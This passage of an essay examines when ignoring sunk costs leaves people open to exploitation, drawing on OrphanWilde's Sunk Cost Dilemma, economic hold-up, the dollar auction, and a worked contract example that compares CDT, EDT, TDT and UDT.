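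Doody's explanation is that the first contestant could have hidden her mistake by taking the beach holiday, while the second would have revealed hers whichever box she took. The desire to hide such mistakes, which he also uses to explain the opera case, gives the first contestant a reason to take the beach holiday. Ignoring that reason can be irrational at that moment, even if no rule ties her to her past.

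Doody calls his evolutionary explanation of this desire speculative, and he leaves open whether the time-slice view is true. He cites evidence that concern for one's image also motivates people in private, so the account could apply to a woman who had told nobody about her run. But it can't explain why the rescued hitchhiker should pay the driver, since under UDT he would have the same reason to pay even if he didn't care how his choices looked.

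## Whether ignoring past costs can be exploited

*Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* quotes a commenter who recommends avoiding the sunk cost fallacy by periodically pretending to have been teleported into one's current situation. A client who knows that a contractor thinks this way can exploit her by waiting until she has done most of the work and then repeatedly asking for more. He keeps each request small enough that the payment for finishing is still worth more to her than the remaining work. She agrees every time, and can end up much worse off than if she had never started.

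### The Sunk Cost Dilemma

*Visions and Mirages*, which OrphanWilde posted on LessWrong in May 2015, calls this the Sunk Cost Dilemma. An opponent was adding the new steps that the worker in that post kept discovering. OrphanWilde's company once had a client who kept adding database fields that were harder and harder to calculate. The company assumed good faith and realised what was happening only when the client began deleting and renaming columns.

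Another of OrphanWilde's examples involves two neighbours putting up a fence. Suppose each has agreed to do 100 units of work and values the finished fence at 125. When each has done 75, one says he has hurt his back. Doing the remaining 50 alone is still worthwhile for the other neighbour, so she finishes the fence and ends with 0 instead of 25, while he ends with 50. She would do the same whether or not he was really hurt.

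Most commenters replied that an agent with correct forecasts would expect the additions. One worked out what the agent should estimate. If a job needs 10 days and the client will add a third of whatever estimate he gets, the right estimate is 15 days, because a third of 15 is 5. If he instead adds a fraction a of the estimate, the right estimate is 10/(1 − a) days. If a is 1 or more, no estimate is large enough and the job will never end.

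OrphanWilde answered that the opponent adapts. The opponent might have a spy in the firm and base each demand on the firm's latest forecast, so that continuing always looks better than stopping. OrphanWilde also told the commenters that they had been "mugged" themselves, because they kept looking for an error in the worker's estimates when they should have been looking for someone who gained from the extra work.

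The commenters are right that someone who can foresee that a project will take more work than it is worth should turn it down. But good forecasts may not help after the project has started. The neighbour with 50 units of work left can know exactly how much remains and still do better by finishing.

OrphanWilde blames this on avoiding the sunk cost fallacy, but someone who commits the fallacy is even easier to exploit. If the neighbour would feel as bad about wasting her first 75 units of work as about losing another 30, she would do up to 155 more to finish the fence.

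### Hold-up

Economists call a similar problem hold-up. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, credit Victor Goldberg with the term and illustrate the problem with a printing press. Its owner rents it to a publisher for $5,500 a day, which just covers her $4,000 in fixed costs and $1,500 in running costs. Once the press is in place, the best offer from anyone else is $3,500.

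The publisher can now refuse to pay more than $4,000. That leaves the owner $2,500 after running costs, compared with $2,000 from the other customer, so she accepts, although she now loses $1,500 a day on the whole investment. She can also hold up the publisher if he has no other press available quickly, by alleging breakdowns or high maintenance costs and demanding a higher rent.

The owner isn't making a mistake by ignoring her fixed costs, but if she had expected the hold-up, she might never have installed the press. Klein and colleagues point out that people who fear hold-up avoid specialised investments and pay for standby facilities they would not otherwise need. One remedy is for a single firm to own both businesses, which may be why newspapers generally own their presses while book publishers, who are in less of a hurry, generally don't. Another is a contract, though even an enforceable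 one may not be enough if a lawsuit would delay production. Shavell (2007) describes how courts sometimes void contracts made under such pressure or limit the price. For example, a limit on what a rescuer can charge a ship in distress still lets the two agree on a tow.

### The dollar auction

*The Dollar Auction game* (Shubik, 1971) introduced an auction in which the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the two highest bidders must both pay their bids. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains why the bidding can pass a dollar. If A has bid 95 cents and B has bid a dollar, A loses 95 cents by stopping but only 5 cents by bidding $1.05 and winning. B then has the same reason to bid again. Shubik ran the auction at parties and reported that total payments of three to five dollars were not uncommon.

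A's reasoning leaves out the chance that B will bid again. If bids rise in steps of 5 cents, raising costs the trailing bidder another 10 cents, however much he has already bid. *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017) describes an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither bidder can improve on alone) in which the trailing bidder raises with probability 0.9. After he raises, his rival is the one trailing and stops with probability 0.1. The extra 10 cents therefore buys a one-in-ten chance of a dollar, so he is indifferent between raising and stopping.

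In all of Ødegaard and Zheng's equilibria, the auctioneer expects at the outset to collect no more than the dollar is worth. In one, nobody challenges the first bid. They therefore suggest that bidders may escalate because they fail to coordinate, without any sunk cost fallacy. This may not fully explain the bidding at Shubik's parties. Starting from bids of 5 and 10 cents, the two bids' total reaches $3 only after 29 more raises, which has a probability of 0.9²⁹, or about 5 per cent, in the two-bidder equilibrium.

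In *Trilateral escalation in the dollar auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2022), a third bidder may try to overtake the leader, but drops out if he falls too far behind. He drops out because the additional cost of catching up would be too high, and what he has already bid is still sunk.

Ignoring sunk costs can even be an advantage. O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, calculates that if two rational bidders have $2.50 each, the first should bid 60 cents and the other should not bid. The figure comes from working backwards. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 would gain by spending another 95 cents to reach the $2.50 limit and win the dollar, so a rival with a lower bid should give up. By the same reasoning, someone who has bid 60 cents would gain by going to $1.55. A rival who has bid nothing would need to spend more than a dollar to stop her, so she wins and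 gains 40 cents. Her opening bid deters him because he knows that she will treat it as sunk.

### A contract with a late demand

A hypothetical contract shows how the four decision theories differ. It pays 100 on completion and requires work costing 60. After the contractor has spent the 60, the client refuses to pay anything unless she does further work costing 90. She has no legal remedy, and the client won't back down.

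If she didn't foresee the demand, she compares 100 − 90 = 10 for doing the extra work with 0 for walking away. She does the work and ends with 100 − 60 − 90 = −50. If she foresees that he will ask and that she will give in, she declines the contract and gets 0. If he knows she would refuse, and doesn't want to lose the project, he never asks and she ends with 40. If he asks anyway and she refuses, she ends with −60.

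Let p be the probability that the client responds to her policy, so that he would make the demand if she would give in but not if she would refuse. Otherwise he makes it whatever her policy is. Signing and then refusing is worth

40p − 60(1 − p) = 100p − 60.

This is better than signing and giving in if p is more than 0.1, and better than declining the contract if p is more than 0.6.

| Theory | Before signing | After the demand |
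| --- | --- | --- |
| CDT | Decline | Do the extra work |
| EDT | Decline | Do the extra work |
| TDT, if the demand counts as depending on her output | Sign if p > 0.6 | Refuse if p > 0.1 |
| UDT | Sign if p > 0.6 | Refuse if p > 0.1 |

By then the contractor knows that the client has made the demand, so under both CDT and EDT she gives in, which is worth 10, rather than walking away, which is worth 0. She can foresee this, so she declines the contract. She could sign if p were above 0.6 and she could first bind herself to refuse in a way that the client would notice. For example, she might deposit 20 with a friend, who would keep it if she ever did unpaid extra work. Giving in would then be worth 10 − 20 = −10, so she would walk away.

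Under UDT she needs no such arrangement, because she chooses her policy for both stages together. If p is 0.8, signing and refusing has an expected value of 20, so she signs. If the client turns out to be one who asks regardless, she refuses and ends up with −60, when giving in would have left her with −50. Anyone who accepts MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs will object to that choice. If p is only 0.3, she doesn't sign. But if she had signed by mistake, she would still refuse the demand, because a policy of refusing has an expected value of −30 and a policy of giving in has one of −50.

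The result for TDT assumes the reading in which Parfit's hitchhiker pays the driver, and that the agent still gives p its earlier value. The kind of client she has doesn't depend on her choice, so she might have to treat the demand as evidence about the client. The strength of that evidence depends on whether she is someone who refuses, which is what she is trying to decide.

None of the theories needs to give weight to the 60. If the first stage had cost c, signing and then refusing would be worth 100p − c, and signing and then giving in would be worth 10 − c. Refusing is better when p is more than 0.1, whatever c is. The size of c affects only whether she should sign, which she decides before spending it.

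A contractor following CDT can also refuse if other clients are watching. Refusing costs her 10 now. If refusing gives her a probability r of getting another contract worth 40, which she would otherwise have had to decline, she should refuse when 40r is more than 10, which means r is more than 1/4. OrphanWilde similarly recommends a reputation for not ignoring sunk costs. But the clients only need to believe that she refuses such demands, whatever her reason.

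### Caps on total spending

OrphanWilde also suggests deciding in advance how much effort to put in before stopping. When fixing someone else's code to a deadline, OrphanWilde reserves enough time to rewrite it from scratch. The contractor could likewise cap her total spending at 100. She would then refuse the client's demand, because meeting it would bring her total to 60 + 90 = 150.

A cap on total spending makes past costs count against finishing, the opposite of the usual sunk cost fallacy. Let v be the value of finishing, c the amount already spent and d the amount still needed. Someone who ignores sunk costs finishes if d is less than v. Someone who hates waste might finish if d is less than v + kc, where k measures how much she minds wasting what she has spent. Someone with a total cap of B finishes only if d is at most B − c.

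| Already spent | Most she would spend to finish: hates waste (k = ½) | Ignores sunk costs | Cap of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 130 | 100 | 40 |
| 80 | 140 | 100 | 20 |

The contractor who caps her total spending stops sooner the more she has already spent. By Doody's definition she still honours a sunk cost, because she would spend 90 on the work to earn the 100 if she had spent nothing so far. Most investors in Chip Heath's experiment behaved as if they had such a cap, refusing further investment that would have taken their total spending above the return.

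A cap is attractive mainly because it limits the damage if the contractor misjudges the client. Without one, she could agree to three successive demands for 90, each supposedly the last, and her final result would fall from −50 to −140 and then −230. But a cap also stops her when nobody is exploiting her. If the extra 90 of work comes from unexpected rock under the site, p is 0, and walking away turns a loss of 50 into a loss of 60.

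The right level is also hard to choose. A client who knows her cap is 100 can demand 40 of extra work and take her whole profit. A cap of 60 would prevent this, but it would also make her abandon a job after an honest overrun of 5, even though finishing would have left her with 35.

She may also exceed her cap. Ødegaard and Zheng point out that a bidder who has decided when to drop out of the dollar auction may change his mind when the time comes, because his earlier bids are sunk and one more small raise would put him back in the lead. A contractor following CDT or EDT would exceed her cap for the same reason unless something bound her to it. Under UDT, she keeps to it if it was part of the best policy.

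### When both sides commit

The client can make commitments too. Suppose the original job is worth 140 to him, so he gains 40 after paying the contractor, and the extra work is worth another 90. If she walks away, he gets 0. He could commit to making the demand and never withdrawing it. If she learns this after spending her 60, and hasn't made a commitment of her own, she does best to give in, and he gains 130. But if she has already committed to refusing, he does best not to ask. Each of them therefore wants to commit first. He also has a reason to hide his commitment until she has spent the 60, because she would decline the contract if she knew about it.

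Let q be the probability that she will give in to a client who has committed himself. His expected payoff is 130q if he commits himself and 40 if he keeps to the contract, so he should commit himself if q is more than about 0.31. If she thinks p is 0.7 and he thinks q is 0.4, she expects 10 from signing and refusing, and he expects 52 from committing himself. If both go ahead, she ends with −60 and he gets nothing, although the original contract would have given each of them 40.

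Similar threats are possible in the dollar auction. Conversable Economist suggests that a bidder might vow to bid forever unless her rival stops, but notes that he may not believe her. If both bidders made and kept this vow, the auction would never end.

UDT doesn't determine who should give way, because the best policy for each side depends on how the other would respond to it. The two sides can't both wait to predict the other before choosing a policy. If they commit early to avoid this problem, both may be relying on poor estimates. Soto saw this danger in agents with different priors.

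A shared idea of fairness could prevent the conflict. According to *Crying Over Spilt Milk*, under some conditions a norm can evolve that lets both parties first recover what they invested and then share the remaining surplus equally. The contractor would recover her 60 and get half of the remaining 80, for a total of 100, the contract price. An equal split of the 140 that ignored her investment would pay her only 70. Carmichael and MacLeod (2003), in *Caring About Sunk Costs*, likewise show that caring about sunk costs can help people invest efficiently in a simple model of joint production.

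Like Schwarz's proud blackmail victim, a contractor who cares about this norm could refuse the client's demand even under CDT, if her dislike of the unfair bargain outweighs the 10 she would gain from finishing.
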